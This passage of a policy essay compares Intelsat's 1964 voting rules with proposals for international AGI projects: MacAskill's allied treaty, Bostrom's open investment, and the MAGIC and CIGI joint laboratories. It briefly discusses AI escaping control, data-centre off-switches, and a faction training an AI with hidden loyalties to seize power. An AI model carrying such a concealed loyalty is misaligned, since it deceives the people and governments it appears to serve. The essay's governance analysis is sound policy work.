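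Imposing a satellite system on other countries would have been poor propaganda for the United States, which also needed some cooperation from them. Radio frequencies were assigned by an international body in which each country had one vote, and a satellite link needs a ground station at each end. In August 1962 Congress therefore provided for a private company, the Communications Satellite Corporation (COMSAT), to build the system with other countries. COMSAT (1978) later wrote that its mandate was to do this "as expeditiously as practicable".

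No ally had pressed hard for a partnership. The United States committed itself to one before consulting any allies or thinking much about how a shared system would work.

### Temporary terms, then lasting ones

American negotiators kept the first group small. They left out the United Nations because they feared the Soviet Union would cause delays there, and the developing countries because they expected them to demand one vote per country. The western Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system but realised they lacked the technology, so they negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The United States insisted on including Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

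The interim agreement opened for signature on 20 August 1964. Satellite Today's *SSPI Timeline* (2010) lists eleven states whose signatures took legal effect, including the United States, Japan and the Vatican. The full text is in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member paid a share, or quota, of the estimated $200 million cost and held the same share of the satellites and the votes. The quotas were based on estimates of international telephone traffic, and the United States had 60.1 per cent.

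A committee governed the system. Each seat went to a member with a share of at least 1.5 per cent, or to a group of smaller members that reached that figure together. If the committee could not agree unanimously, a simple majority was enough for most matters, so the United States could decide them alone. But on fourteen important matters, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, a proposal needed at least 12.5 percentage points more than the largest member's share. The United States held 60.1 per cent, so the threshold was 72.6 per cent. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 per cent between them, so the United States also needed some European votes.

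On some urgent matters, the Europeans could block a decision for only sixty days. After that, the required margin fell to 8.5 points, which the other three allies could supply. The United States could block any decision, because all the other members together had less than 40 per cent of the vote. In practice, the committee made most of its decisions unanimously.

The allies accepted these terms because they were temporary. Everyone expected the American lead in technology to shrink, which would strengthen Europe's position in the next round of talks. The UK Foreign Office text obliged the United States to call a conference on permanent arrangements, and aimed to have them in force by 1 January 1970. The interim terms stayed in force until the permanent ones took effect on 12 February 1973, so the delay did not disadvantage the United States, which held the majority.

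| | Interim agreement, 1964 | Definitive agreement, 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of the votes | 60.1% at first, never below 50.5% | At most 40% |
| Basis of the shares | Estimated telephone traffic | Actual use of the satellites |
| Body with one vote per country | None | An Assembly of Parties |
| Manager | COMSAT | Intelsat itself, after a transition to 1979 |
| Separate regional systems | Not allowed | Allowed through a set procedure |

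Intelsat launched its first satellite in April 1965 and reached every continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. Its members received the service, a return on their investment, and free access to the inventions and technical data. Their companies could compete for contracts, and where bids were equally good, the committee tried to spread the work in proportion to the quotas. The Soviet Union's own system, Intersputnik, started in 1971 but remained small. From the 1980s, Intelsat lost market share to regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

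The allies did better under Intelsat than Britain did under the Quebec Agreement. Congress had approved the principle before the talks began, and the treaty was public and set a date for renegotiation. But the gradual spread of satellite technology to the allies also helped them.

### Where satellites are a poor guide

An AGI programme might move in the other direction, because the leader's advantage could keep growing in an intelligence explosion. A promise to renegotiate would then favour the leader. Forethought acknowledges that the United States may be less willing to give up influence later if it expects to become more dominant.

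The United States also needed other countries to take part in Intelsat because international calls require a connection at both ends. An AGI system could work without foreign participation, but the United States would still need foreign equipment to build it. The Dutch company ASML makes machines for which chip factories currently have no substitute, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes the most advanced chips. This gives some allies more bargaining power than the Europeans had in 1964, although Forethought expects that more equal partners would take longer to agree. The dependence could end once the United States has enough chips or can make its own.

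Military use is a bigger obstacle. Armed forces built separate classified satellites, and American export rules still made it hard for Intelsat to obtain technical information from them. An AGI that can plan military campaigns and design weapons has no separate civilian version to share. To address this, Forethought proposes giving full access only to a few close allies and less to everyone else.

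Governments also had far more control over space technology than they have over AI. They owned the rockets and had paid for much of the research, while private companies own nearly all the advanced AI chips. Finally, Intelsat could ignore competitors such as Intersputnik because they did it no harm. A second AGI project with weaker safety rules might endanger everyone, so an AGI version of Intelsat would have to stop other projects as well as run its own.

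### What the draft treaty provides

MacAskill's draft defines AGI more strictly than most definitions. A system qualifies only if it can do essentially all economically useful human tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. A committee of experts decides doubtful cases.

Five of the nine founding members (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing arrangement. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are included because chip production depends on them. Other governments can become members later by buying equity. Companies worth more than $1 trillion can do the same, but they get no vote.

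MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding members, despite its chip factories, to make it easier for China to join. Intelsat faced the same problem. According to the membership record in the United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981), the government in Taipei withdrew in December 1976 and the government in Beijing joined in August 1977.

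Members promise not to train models with more than 10^27 FLOP outside the project unless the organisation approves. That is ten times the level at which President Biden's order required companies to report. An approved run must be open to oversight, to verify that the model is not gaining the ability to automate much of AI research. The organisation can change the threshold as algorithms improve.

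A non-member state is "in good standing" if it verifiably stays below the threshold and does not attack members. It receives a share of the profits, access to some models over the internet, and the right to trade in products made with AI. Members also promise not to use AI against its sovereignty. States that refuse these terms lose all AI-related trade.

The organisation would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to build the models, and would own the results. It would pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise be. This would bring AGI sooner, even though the plan is meant to reduce risk. MacAskill accepts this drawback because a project far ahead of its competitors could stop at the most dangerous moments without being overtaken.

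Funding is a serious difficulty. He expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade, and founders would invest in proportion to their equity. If the project cost that much in total, the eight founders other than the United States would owe a combined $150 billion, an average of about $19 billion each. By comparison, Intelsat's entire first budget was $200 million.

### Who can decide what

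Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) bases its voting rules on the idea that allies need real influence over only a few decisions and that the United States can make the rest. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity, and the other eight founders would together hold 15 per cent. Another 10 per cent would go to states in good standing, half divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale.

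Ordinary decisions need a simple majority. Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. Major decisions include which company gets the work, which values the model must follow, when to deploy it, whether to release its weights, and how to enforce the treaty.

The draft gives companies equity without votes, and seems to do the same for non-members in good standing. It does not specify whether these non-voting shares still count towards the total. If they do, a majority is more than 50 per cent of all equity and two thirds is 66.7 per cent. The United States, with 52 per cent, then wins every ordinary vote alone. All nine founders together have 52 + 15 = 67 per cent, just enough for a major decision even if every other shareholder objects.

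The margin is only a third of a percentage point. The founders other than the United States have an average of 15 ÷ 8, or about 1.9 per cent, each. If an average one dissents, the remaining founders have 65.1 per cent and need votes from later members. If companies had bought all the shares for sale, nobody could supply those votes. Any founder with more than a third of a point would then have a veto, which is surely not what MacAskill intends.

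It is more natural to assume that only shares that carry a vote are counted. The table shows how the American position changes as more states gain votes. "Five allies" means five founders with average holdings.

| Who votes | Total votes | United States alone | United States and five allies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | 91.6% |
| Founders, and states that buy the whole 23% | 90 | 57.8% | 68.2% |
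| All of these, and states in good standing | 100 | 52.0% | 61.4% |

At the start, the United States would have more than two thirds of the votes by itself. It would lose that position only when later members had acquired more than 11 points, because 52 is two thirds of 78. Until then, only the second test would restrain it. That test requires six of the nine founders to agree, so the United States would need the support of five others. Any four founders could block a major decision, such as the four chip-producing founders or the four Five Eyes partners. But this test appears only in MacAskill's summary of the proposal. His treaty text requires just two thirds of the votes, which would let the United States make every decision alone in the early years.

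Even with both tests in place, the allies can only block decisions. Enforcing the treaty is a major decision, and the other shareholders together never hold more than 48 per cent of the votes, so they could not vote to punish the United States if it broke the rules. This draft gives the United States the veto over its own punishment that Baruch fought in 1946 to deny to any great power.

### Off-switches and divided keys

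The draft therefore relies on hardware to protect the allies. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in the other founding countries. Leaders of every founding country would have access to off-switches for the data centres, in case the American government seized the centres after AGI had been built there.

Nobody could decrypt the encrypted weights without the agreement of two thirds of the founders. MacAskill suggests using Shamir's secret sharing, in which the key is the point where a curve crosses the vertical axis and each founder receives a different point on the curve. If the curve's equation is of the fifth degree, six points determine the curve and reveal the key. Five points fit one such curve for every possible key, so five founders acting together would learn nothing about the key.

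This works well for stored copies, but a computer normally has to decrypt the weights before it can run the model, and a government in control of the building could try to copy them then. Founders would need special chips that keep the weights hidden during use, or their own guards inside the American data centres. Half of the computing power would also be on American soil, where engineers might find a way to disable the switches. The allies' safest asset is the half in their own countries, as long as the project cannot continue without it.

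If each founder had a switch that it could use alone, one nervous government could stop the whole project, and a rival could sabotage it without a missile strike by hacking the weakest member's switch. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) describes a better arrangement. Several foreign countries could each hold a key and regularly send signed messages to the data centres, which would run only while enough messages arrived. With eight such countries and a minimum of three messages, six would have to withhold theirs to stop the data centres.

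MacAskill recognises that the United States might refuse off-switches altogether. In a milder version, each founder would own some of the chips and could destroy only those. Destroying them would weaken the shared project but not stop it, so the allies would have much less protection if the United States stopped sharing.

### Would Washington sign?

MacAskill lists several reasons for the United States to prefer this project to a purely national one. Allies would share the cost, their researchers would be more willing to take part, and American researchers who distrust a government project might join an international one. The United States would get the first claim on advanced chips, and ASML and TSMC would expand production and stop supplying hostile states.

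The supply of chips and talent is the strongest of these attractions. Cost-sharing matters less, because the other founders would pay only 15 per cent and American companies have so far raised enormous sums privately. In return, the United States would give up a good deal of the profit. In the earlier numerical example, racing alone was worth 40 to the leader. Suppose the allied project raises the chance of winning 100 from 0.6 to 0.8 and halves the 0.2 chance of losing 100 in a disaster. If the United States receives 52 per cent of the winnings, joining is worth

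0.8 × 52 − 0.1 × 100 = 31.6

to it, so it does better alone. But some of what it gains cannot be divided by equity. If half the value of winning is safety from a rival's domination, which the United States would keep in full, a shared victory is worth 50 + 26 = 76. Joining is then worth 50.8. A government that mainly fears losing might sign willingly, while one that mainly wants the profits would sign only under pressure.

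MacAskill suggests that allies could apply pressure by withholding chipmaking machines, selling them to China instead, forbidding their citizens to work on American projects, closing their markets, or building a rival AGI, as European countries built Airbus to compete with Boeing. A few states might threaten attacks on data centres. In the example, if allies could cut the leader's chance of winning alone to 0.5 and raise its rival's chance by the same amount, racing would be worth 30, slightly less than the 31.6 from joining.

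Most of these threats would be hard to carry out. Withholding machines affects future chips but not those already installed, so it may work too slowly. An ally that armed China would be helping the country it probably fears more. Germany and the Netherlands cannot close their markets on their own, because the European Union makes trade policy for all its members. Japan, South Korea and Germany also depend on American military protection, which Washington could threaten to withdraw in reply. TSMC, whose chips are the most immediate need, is in Taiwan, which the draft leaves out of the founding group.

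MacAskill replies that the threats need not be very credible, since the United States would still control most of what happens. He also expects governments to take greater risks if they believe an intelligence explosion is close. He thinks such a project is more likely if American leaders believe this, but that they probably won't. President Trump opposes global regulation of AI and would have an obvious objection to a treaty that let four allies block an American deployment.

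### A bloc of middle powers

The draft would have a small group of democracies agree among themselves before approaching Washington. Such countries, which are rich and technically capable but individually unable to match the United States or China, are often called middle powers. Negotiating as a group, they could refuse terms that each would otherwise have to accept.

The Intelsat negotiations partly support the idea that allies should bargain as a bloc. The Europeans did so, and won a say over important decisions and a promise of new talks, although they had no rival system to threaten the Americans with. Forethought adds that bargaining with one bloc was quicker than a series of separate talks, so the Americans benefited too. But the United States also brought in three other allies to dilute the bloc's votes, and it could do something similar in negotiations over AGI, perhaps by offering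 Britain early access to models in return for a separate deal, or promising South Korea a large order for memory chips.

To hold together, the group would have to settle some things before the talks began, such as agreeing not to sign separately and deciding how to compensate members with valuable exports if those exports stopped. Members could also put their own money into chips and researchers, which would be useful even if Washington refused to negotiate. Britain's experience between 1941 and 1943 suggests they should not wait long.

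Membership of the bloc would also matter after the agreement was signed. If the other eight founders started as a united bloc, four could leave it and the remaining four could still block a major decision. But they would lose this power if the United States bought or built enough capacity at home to leave the project. The first agreement should therefore spread the data centres and technical knowledge quickly, rather than promise to do so once AGI exists.

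The renegotiation date has a similar weakness. MacAskill would replace the interim treaty no more than five years after AGI, and by 2045 at the latest. Five years with AGI could be long enough for an intelligence explosion, after which the allies might have nothing left to bargain with. If the interim terms also continued until everyone agreed on new ones, as Intelsat's did, the United States could keep its majority indefinitely. An earlier deadline, with the American share falling automatically if talks failed, would protect the allies better, but the United States would find it harder to accept.

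### The case against a single Western project

*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by MacAskill's colleagues at Forethought, concludes with great uncertainty that centralising Western AGI development would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. Competing companies have experts who can recognise misconduct at a rival and a reason to expose it. They also have to sell good models to the public to stay in business, so more people get the benefits of advanced AI, whereas a single project could keep its best systems for itself.

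It would also be much closer to the American government, and a small group could use the project to seize power. For example, they could train an AI to have secret loyalties, so that it seemed to serve everyone but would obey one person at a decisive moment. Rules could forbid this, but Forethought doubts that they would restrain a project that had already become enormously powerful, and competition is harder to abolish than a rule.

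Sharing the project with allies reduces the danger but does not remove it. Under MacAskill's proposal, the founding members would vote on the values the model must follow, and could forbid loyalty to any country or person. But a secret loyalty would be inserted during training, when the United States makes the everyday decisions. Allied governments would need their own engineers inside the project, with the right to inspect the training data and test the finished model.

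Another objection is bureaucracy. A public project might choose contractors for political reasons, and researchers with no competitors might try fewer ideas. Letting one country make routine decisions would help, which is why the draft limits allied votes to a short list of issues. Some delay might even be welcome at the most dangerous stage, as long as a less careful competitor does not catch up.

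Forethought finds security arguments both for and against a single project. A single project has fewer systems to defend and can draw on the best government protection, but it is also a more tempting target, and China would try harder to steal from it. A very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones combined. Centralisation would probably do more to stop weaker groups from stealing weights than to stop China. Giving nine governments access would add targets, and Klaus Fuchs's spying on the Manhattan Project shows that a spy need not come from the leading country.

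Forethought questions the claim, often made by supporters of centralisation, that it will happen anyway as training becomes more expensive. If AGI brings in more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. Governments could also prevent one company from getting too far ahead by making it sell older models to competitors. For example, it might have to share the weights of any model trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would preserve competition, but it would also spread dangerous abilities to more organisations and leave each with less time to stop and solve a safety problem.

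The choice between one project and several therefore depends on which danger is worse. If an AI that escapes control is the more likely disaster, one cautious project with a long lead is attractive. If careful companies can control AGI, the larger danger may be the people who control the only AGI. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from uncontrolled AI below 10 per cent, which helps explain why it prefers several projects. MacAskill still tentatively favours an allied project, but he has become more hesitant since he wrote the draft. This is partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives might lead companies to make AI safe. He does not plan to continue this line of work.

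### China outside the founding group

A coalition that pools Western chips and money could also frighten China into racing faster. China might merge its own laboratories, put more effort into theft, or blockade Taiwan. MacAskill's plan for much larger training runs would give the Chinese government more reason to be afraid. Forethought also worries that a project founded to beat China would be politically hard to pause, however long its lead.

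MacAskill proposes inviting China to join as an ordinary member, because he presumes the United States would not accept it as a founder. Otherwise, China could stop frontier training and remain outside in good standing. It would then receive equity based on its population, about 17 per cent of the world's, which would come to about 0.9 per cent of the total if every country qualified. That is a poor offer to the second most advanced AI power. China could buy more shares, but the founders together could outvote it even if it bought every share for sale.

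The penalty for refusing would also hurt China less than most countries. The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so China has less AI-related trade to lose, and it has its own laboratories. Like the Soviet Union in 1946, China would probably suspect that the United States controlled any international body. The sovereignty promise might reassure China more than the money would, but nobody could make the coalition keep that promise once it had superintelligence.

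Defenders of the allied project reasonably answer that the alternative may be an American project with no foreign veto. Four allies that trade heavily with China would have both the votes to block an aggressive use of AGI and a reason to do so. A smaller first group can also agree more quickly, and it can bring China in later if trust improves. Other designs would include China in a joint laboratory from the start, which would be much harder politically.

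### Widely held companies instead

In Bostrom's own proposal, open global investment, one or more companies develop AGI, and people and governments throughout the world buy their shares. This needs no new international body. The government of the country where a company is based sets safety rules, can stop the company from releasing a dangerous product, and promises not to nationalise it or force foreigners to sell their shares. In 2025 Bostrom observed that the world was already fairly close to this, since anyone could buy shares in Google's parent company, and large investors from friendly countries could probably buy into the private laboratories.

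Wide ownership is meant to make the arrangement stable. A foreign government that owns part of a successful AGI company has a little less reason to race against it or sabotage it, and rich Americans with shares have a reason to oppose confiscation. Rival countries could buy shares too, perhaps up to 20 per cent each. Bostrom does not expect this to make them give up their own programmes, but they might pursue them less urgently.

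Bostrom also defends the model as fairer than a project owned by the United States alone. Americans are 4.2 per cent of the world's population. On the Gini scale, where 0 means perfect equality and 1 means that one person has everything, a project owned only by Americans would score about 0.96, even if every American had the same stake. He estimates that ownership of the world's shares now scores between 0.90 and 0.92. The difference is small, and most people would own very little under either arrangement.

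Shares can also give their owners a profit without giving them control. Bostrom imagines three classes of share, with 1, 10 and 1,000 votes per share, and the third class might go to founding parties. Suppose a company has 900 shares of the first class, 90 of the second and 10 of the third. Owners of the third class would get 1 per cent of the profits but 10,000 of the 11,800 votes, or about 85 per cent. Bostrom would like both profits and votes to be spread widely, but the people who set up the company would decide how widely.

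Compared with an AGI version of Intelsat, Bostrom's model is quicker to set up, relies on property law that courts already understand, requires little government money, and would meet less resistance from AI companies. But Bostrom grants that governments may see an official partnership as more legitimate. The country where an AGI company is based would also collect most of the tax on its profits, whereas treaty partners could agree to exempt their own shares from tax.

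The biggest doubt is whether a government that thought its survival was at stake would respect property rights. Bostrom admits that AGI companies may be easier targets for nationalisation than arms manufacturers, because they could earn huge profits with few employees. He proposes to keep some data centres and model weights abroad, write guarantees into treaties, and give foreign countries shared keys that could stop the machines. With those additions, his company would need much of the same diplomacy as MacAskill's organisation. Its advantage is that investors could start now and governments could add the guarantees later, but the allies would then be unprotected during the years when the American government is deciding whether to take over the company.

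Bostrom also concedes that China might be more willing to close its own programme for a project run by governments than for an American company. He thinks both are unlikely at present, and that circumstances which made one possible might do the same for the other. That last claim is doubtful, because a Chinese government that was ready to stop would still want a say in what happened next. Shares in a company under American law would give it much less say than a seat in a shared laboratory would.

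## One laboratory shared by rivals: the MAGIC and CIGI designs

In a joint laboratory, China would sit on the board from the first day and send its own researchers. An allied project would not offer it these roles on equal terms. Two groups have designed joint laboratories. The Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would have a worldwide monopoly on building advanced AI. The laboratory designed by the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, would handle only systems too risky for companies to build but not so risky that nobody should build them.

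### What a laboratory adds to a treaty

In a joint laboratory, the other side's people are there every day, whereas inspectors under an ordinary treaty visit from time to time to look for violations. A Chinese engineer who helps manage a training run sees the data, the chips and the failures, and can recognise a worrying result that a visitor would miss.

Both sides also get the finished system at the same time. Goldstein and Salib (2025) build their argument on this in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a leader that shares its model gives up its lead at once, and neither country can then use AI to dominate the other. The two governments may not trust each other, because either could share an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib propose making the joint laboratory the best in the world, so that each government knows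 it already has the most advanced AI.

Safety research benefits as well, because partners who will receive the same model have no race to lose by being careful.

Goldstein and Salib reject a ban on advanced AI. They argue that cutting nuclear missiles freed money for other things, but giving up frontier models would deprive the United States and China of new medicines, scientific discoveries and a great deal of income. They propose merging two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into an "OpenSeek" that would pay the highest salaries and receive most of both governments' AI funding. It would train one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version.

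The two countries would also divide the computing power for running these models roughly equally, since a country with far fewer chips could run far fewer copies. This may be the hardest term for the United States to accept. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) puts the American share of the world's AI compute at about 75 per cent. If the chips that run models are distributed the same way, an equal division would move a third of American capacity to China, even if China already had all the rest. In November 2026 the United States was instead making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips.

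OpenSeek would also stay ahead only as long as neither government backed a stronger laboratory at home. Goldstein and Salib rely on money and talent to ensure this, whereas MAGIC relies on a prohibition.

### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban everywhere else

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) combines the laboratory with a global moratorium. Every member state would ban training runs on its territory above a set amount of compute, and only MAGIC could exceed that limit. Cloud companies, which rent computing power to almost all AI developers, would refuse larger jobs. These companies already track the size of training runs for business reasons, so Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis think governments would need no new monitoring at home. Later, members would keep a register of advanced chips and deny chips, chip designs and chipmaking equipment to states that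 stayed outside or broke the rules.

MAGIC would lower its limit as algorithms improved. Hausenloy and colleagues say that narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue. But a limit that keeps falling would eventually affect companies with no interest in AGI.

MAGIC would put safety ahead of speed. Its staff would start at the level of the best existing models, which in 2023 meant GPT-4, and look for designs whose workings they understood and whose limits they could prove. They would build something more capable only after proving the previous model safe, and if they found no proof, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The MAGIC proposal concedes that there is little evidence yet for these safer designs, so the first step could take many years. A government that mainly fears disaster could accept that delay, but one that joined for the economic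 benefits might not.

Even safety findings could be dangerous. If MAGIC's staff learned to get GPT-4's abilities from a much smaller model of the usual opaque kind, anyone who applied the same method to the largest models would make them far more capable. MAGIC would therefore vet its research before sharing it, even with scientists from member states.

The laboratory's first products would be scientific discoveries from narrow AI systems like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. An extra copy of a discovery costs little or nothing, so every member could have one. General-purpose AI would come later, and members would then have to divide much larger profits. All states could join the moratorium and share in the benefits, but only a small, carefully selected group of people would do the most sensitive research.

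Hausenloy and colleagues imagine the United States and a few other countries imposing national moratoria and later turning them into a treaty. They deliberately leave aside whether this is politically possible. One of their precedents is the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. That precedent is less encouraging than it looks, because manufacturers had substitutes to sell, whereas MAGIC's members would have to ban the product first and hope that their scientists invented a substitute.

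### CIGI: a laboratory for one level of risk

CIGI's researchers gave the laboratory a narrower role. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024) proposed a general treaty on AI with a separate safety protocol that would sort AI systems into four levels of risk.

| Assessed risk to the world | What the protocol would allow |
|---|---|
| Negligible | Development anywhere, under whatever rules each country chooses |
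| Manageable | Development under a licence that meets common standards, for example on outside safety tests and the security of model weights |
| Tolerable | Development and use only in the joint laboratory |
| Unacceptable | No development until better safety methods reduce the risk |

The proposal gives policing to an agency rather than the laboratory, political decisions to a council, scientific advice to a commission and disputes to a separate body. This seems wiser than having one institution both build dangerous AI and judge how dangerous it is.

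Politicians would decide how much risk to accept, and scientists would estimate how much a given system posed. Cass-Beggs and colleagues point to nuclear power, where operators typically have to keep the chance of severe damage to a reactor's core below one in 10,000 a year. Scientists have no comparably reliable way to estimate the risk from an AI system, so two governments could put the same model in different rows of the table. The model's developer would have a strong interest in the outcome, because it would lose the right to develop any model that moved up to the third row.

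CIGI's *A Joint International AI Lab* (Cass-Beggs, da Mota and Reddy, 2025) focuses on the laboratory itself and compares it with a domestic "AGI Manhattan Project". The paper covers the laboratory's functions and governance, the protection of its research, and what the laboratory should do if AI development creates a global security threat.

CIGI has also explored where the national alternative might lead. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota report on a workshop that CIGI and Canada's Privy Council Office held in March 2025 for about 30 officials, researchers and people from the AI industry. In one scenario, set in 2030, the United States and China have each merged their AI companies into a state project, and both have built a superintelligence that they can control. Neither can be confident of defeating the other, and a miscalculation could start a catastrophic war.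 In another, a single government or company builds such a system first, and a small faction may use it to take power permanently.

A joint laboratory could prevent both outcomes, because the two governments would have the same system and neither would control it alone. A national project would still be quicker to set up and easier to keep secret, and its owner would not have to share the results. Those advantages matter most to a government that expects to win and to keep control of what it builds. Cass-Beggs and da Mota think it highly unrealistic for a government to expect to keep control of a superintelligence built by 2030.

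Their doubt also creates a problem for the laboratory. If nobody can control such a system, it belongs in the bottom row of the table, among the systems that even the joint laboratory is not allowed to build. The laboratory has work to do only if some systems are too dangerous for companies but safe enough for careful scientists, and AI may not stay at that level of danger for long.

A laboratory working close to that line would probably be among the first to see a new danger. Its members would need to agree in advance who may switch off the machines, which governments to warn, and how much to tell them, because a full description of a dangerous ability could help someone else reproduce it.

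### Lessons from the highest-containment laboratories

Cass-Beggs and colleagues draw the proposed laboratory's working rules from Biosafety Level 4 laboratories, where scientists in sealed suits study viruses such as Ebola behind airlocks. These laboratories show that people can work routinely with dangerous material, but also that containment can fail. The South China Morning Post describes a Russian scientist who died in 2004 after pricking her hand with a syringe she had used on infected guinea pigs. It also recalls Bruce Ivins, a researcher at the American military base of Fort Detrick, whom the FBI named after his death as a suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters. Airlocks do little to stop a trusted employee, and employees are an even greater concern for an AI laboratory because they can copy the weights without leaving anything missing.

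Global BioLabs (2023), a survey from King's College London, found that these laboratories have much stronger rules against accidents than against theft and misuse. The rules were weakest for dual-use research, which could help both medicine and weapons. Only one of the 27 countries with such laboratories had comprehensive national legislation on it. Almost all AI research is dual-use, so a joint AI laboratory would need its strongest rules in this area.

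Biology laboratories don't show how rivals should share command, because most of those in the survey answer to only one government and the treaty that bans biological weapons has no inspectors to visit them.

### "CERN for AI" plans leave out the rival

People often call a shared AI laboratory a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage lists questions the phrase leaves open, including who makes the decisions, whether the project builds on private companies, and whether it replaces existing laboratories or works beside them. He was not sure he would keep using the phrase.

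Most plans under this name aim for independence from the United States and China rather than an end to the rivalry between them. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that "bridge powers", much the same countries as the middle powers, pool their resources before they become too dependent on either country. American companies expected to spend more than $300 billion on AI infrastructure in 2025, and China nearly $100 billion, so no bridge power could keep up alone. Joshua Tan, Diane Coyle and two colleagues propose a similar "Airbus for AI" (Public AI, 2025), a public-private laboratory with open infrastructure and democratic values.

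The European Union has gone furthest, though mainly in buying computers. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI data centres and compared the scheme to CERN. That November it started a much smaller research programme, with €107 million for its pilot phase. In 2026 the best-known models still came from American and Chinese companies, and no multinational public laboratory appears to be competing with them.

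These plans may be good industrial policy, but they could not serve the purpose of a joint laboratory. CERN's founding convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results, and a laboratory that builds AGI could not safely do either. The legal scholar Kevin Frazier concludes from CERN's history and structure that a CERN for AI is unlikely to work. He prefers a panel like the one that assesses climate science, which would cost less and suit a field whose researchers are spread across many institutions. Such a panel could help governments agree on the facts, but it would not show rival governments what each was building.

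### The Space Station: a national project that admitted a rival

The International Space Station, a large laboratory that rivals built together, began as a national project. In January 1984 President Reagan told NASA to build a permanently crewed station within a decade and invited America's allies to take part. Canada, Japan and nine European countries signed an agreement with the United States in September 1988.

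By June 1993 the project's costs had risen far above the original estimate of $8 billion and nothing had flown. That month the House of Representatives came within one vote of cancelling it. Russia had a working station, Mir, and years of experience keeping crews alive in orbit, but very little money after the end of the Soviet Union. In September the American and Russian governments agreed to combine their plans, and in December the partners formally invited Russia to join.

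The United States also had security reasons. It wanted Russian rocket engineers to have work at home so that they would not build missiles for other countries, and it pressed Russia to restrict exports of rocket technology. A $400 million contract with the Russian space agency helped. The partners signed a new agreement in January 1998, and the first crew moved into the station nearly three years later.

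The agreement let the partners share a station while keeping most of their technical knowledge to themselves. Each partner kept legal control of the modules it supplied, and none had to hand over technology that its own export laws protected. Engineers needed to know only how the parts connected. The partners also came to depend on one another. Russian engines help to keep the station in orbit, American solar panels provide much of its power, and between 2011 and 2020 American astronauts could reach it only on Russian spacecraft.

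That dependence probably explains why the partnership survived Russia's invasion of Ukraine. CERN, which could operate without Russia, ended its cooperation with Russian institutes in November 2024.

An AGI laboratory would start with few of the International Space Station's advantages. In 1993 Russia had lost its contest with the United States and needed money, whereas China has money and is still competing. No government thought the station would bring military dominance. Most importantly, a partner that left the laboratory with the model's weights and had enough chips could run it alone, but no partner could run its part of the station alone.

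The United States has not even offered China the terms of the International Space Station. Since 2011 Congress has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government except under special conditions, and China has built its own station.

The order of events may be the most useful part of the precedent. The United States started alone, brought in its allies, and admitted Russia, its rival, when the project needed help that Russia could sell. An allied AGI project could grow into a joint laboratory in the same way. But more than four years passed between the invitation to Russia and the new agreement, and an intelligence explosion might not leave that much time.

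### Secrets between partners

Each government would worry that the other was learning its methods. Goldstein and Salib welcome such leaks, because the point is for both sides to advance together. This is a good answer for research done in the laboratory itself, but it is less reassuring to the country that is ahead, whose researchers would arrive with several years of unpublished methods. That country would in effect be sharing those methods in order to join, and could ask for a larger share of the benefits in return.

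MAGIC would limit leaks through strict compartmentalisation, background checks, monitoring of employees' private lives and prison sentences for disclosure. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that secrets can be kept. It is a poor example, because Soviet spies inside the project were reporting on it.

Dividing the work into compartments also conflicts with the laboratory's main purpose, because a Chinese scientist confined to one compartment cannot assure Beijing that nothing alarming is happening in the next. The partners could let a few trusted people from each side see everything while ordinary staff saw only their own work. Those few would still report to their own governments, so governments that cannot accept this should not build a joint laboratory.

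### A partner that walks out

France agreed in 2004 to help China build its first Biosafety Level 4 laboratory, in Wuhan. China got the laboratory, but most of the joint research that French scientists had expected never took place. A partner in an AI laboratory might likewise take what it needed and leave.

The earlier numerical example suggests how much this matters. Racing was worth 40 to the leader and 0 to its rival, and a deal gave them 60 and 40. Suppose a quarrel over something else breaks up the laboratory, and each side goes home with the same model. They then race as equals, each with a 0.4 chance of winning and the old 0.2 chance of disaster, which is worth 40 − 20 = 20 to each. If *p* is the chance of a break-up, joining is worth

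60(1 − *p*) + 20*p* = 60 − 40*p*

to the leader, which will join if *p* is at most one half. Without a laboratory, it could accept at most a one in three chance of successful cheating. A laboratory that builds AGI also carries some risk of its own. If that risk is 5 per cent, success is worth 0.95 × 60 − 5 = 52 to the leader, and *p* can be at most three eighths.

The rival has no reason to leave for an equal race, since staying gives it a payoff of 40. With the risk of disaster at 0.2, it gains by leaving only if its chance of winning afterwards is above 0.6. A partner that meant to leave would therefore stockpile chips at home and stay until the work was almost done. Contracts that forbid scientists to do similar work elsewhere would be useless if their own government ordered it.

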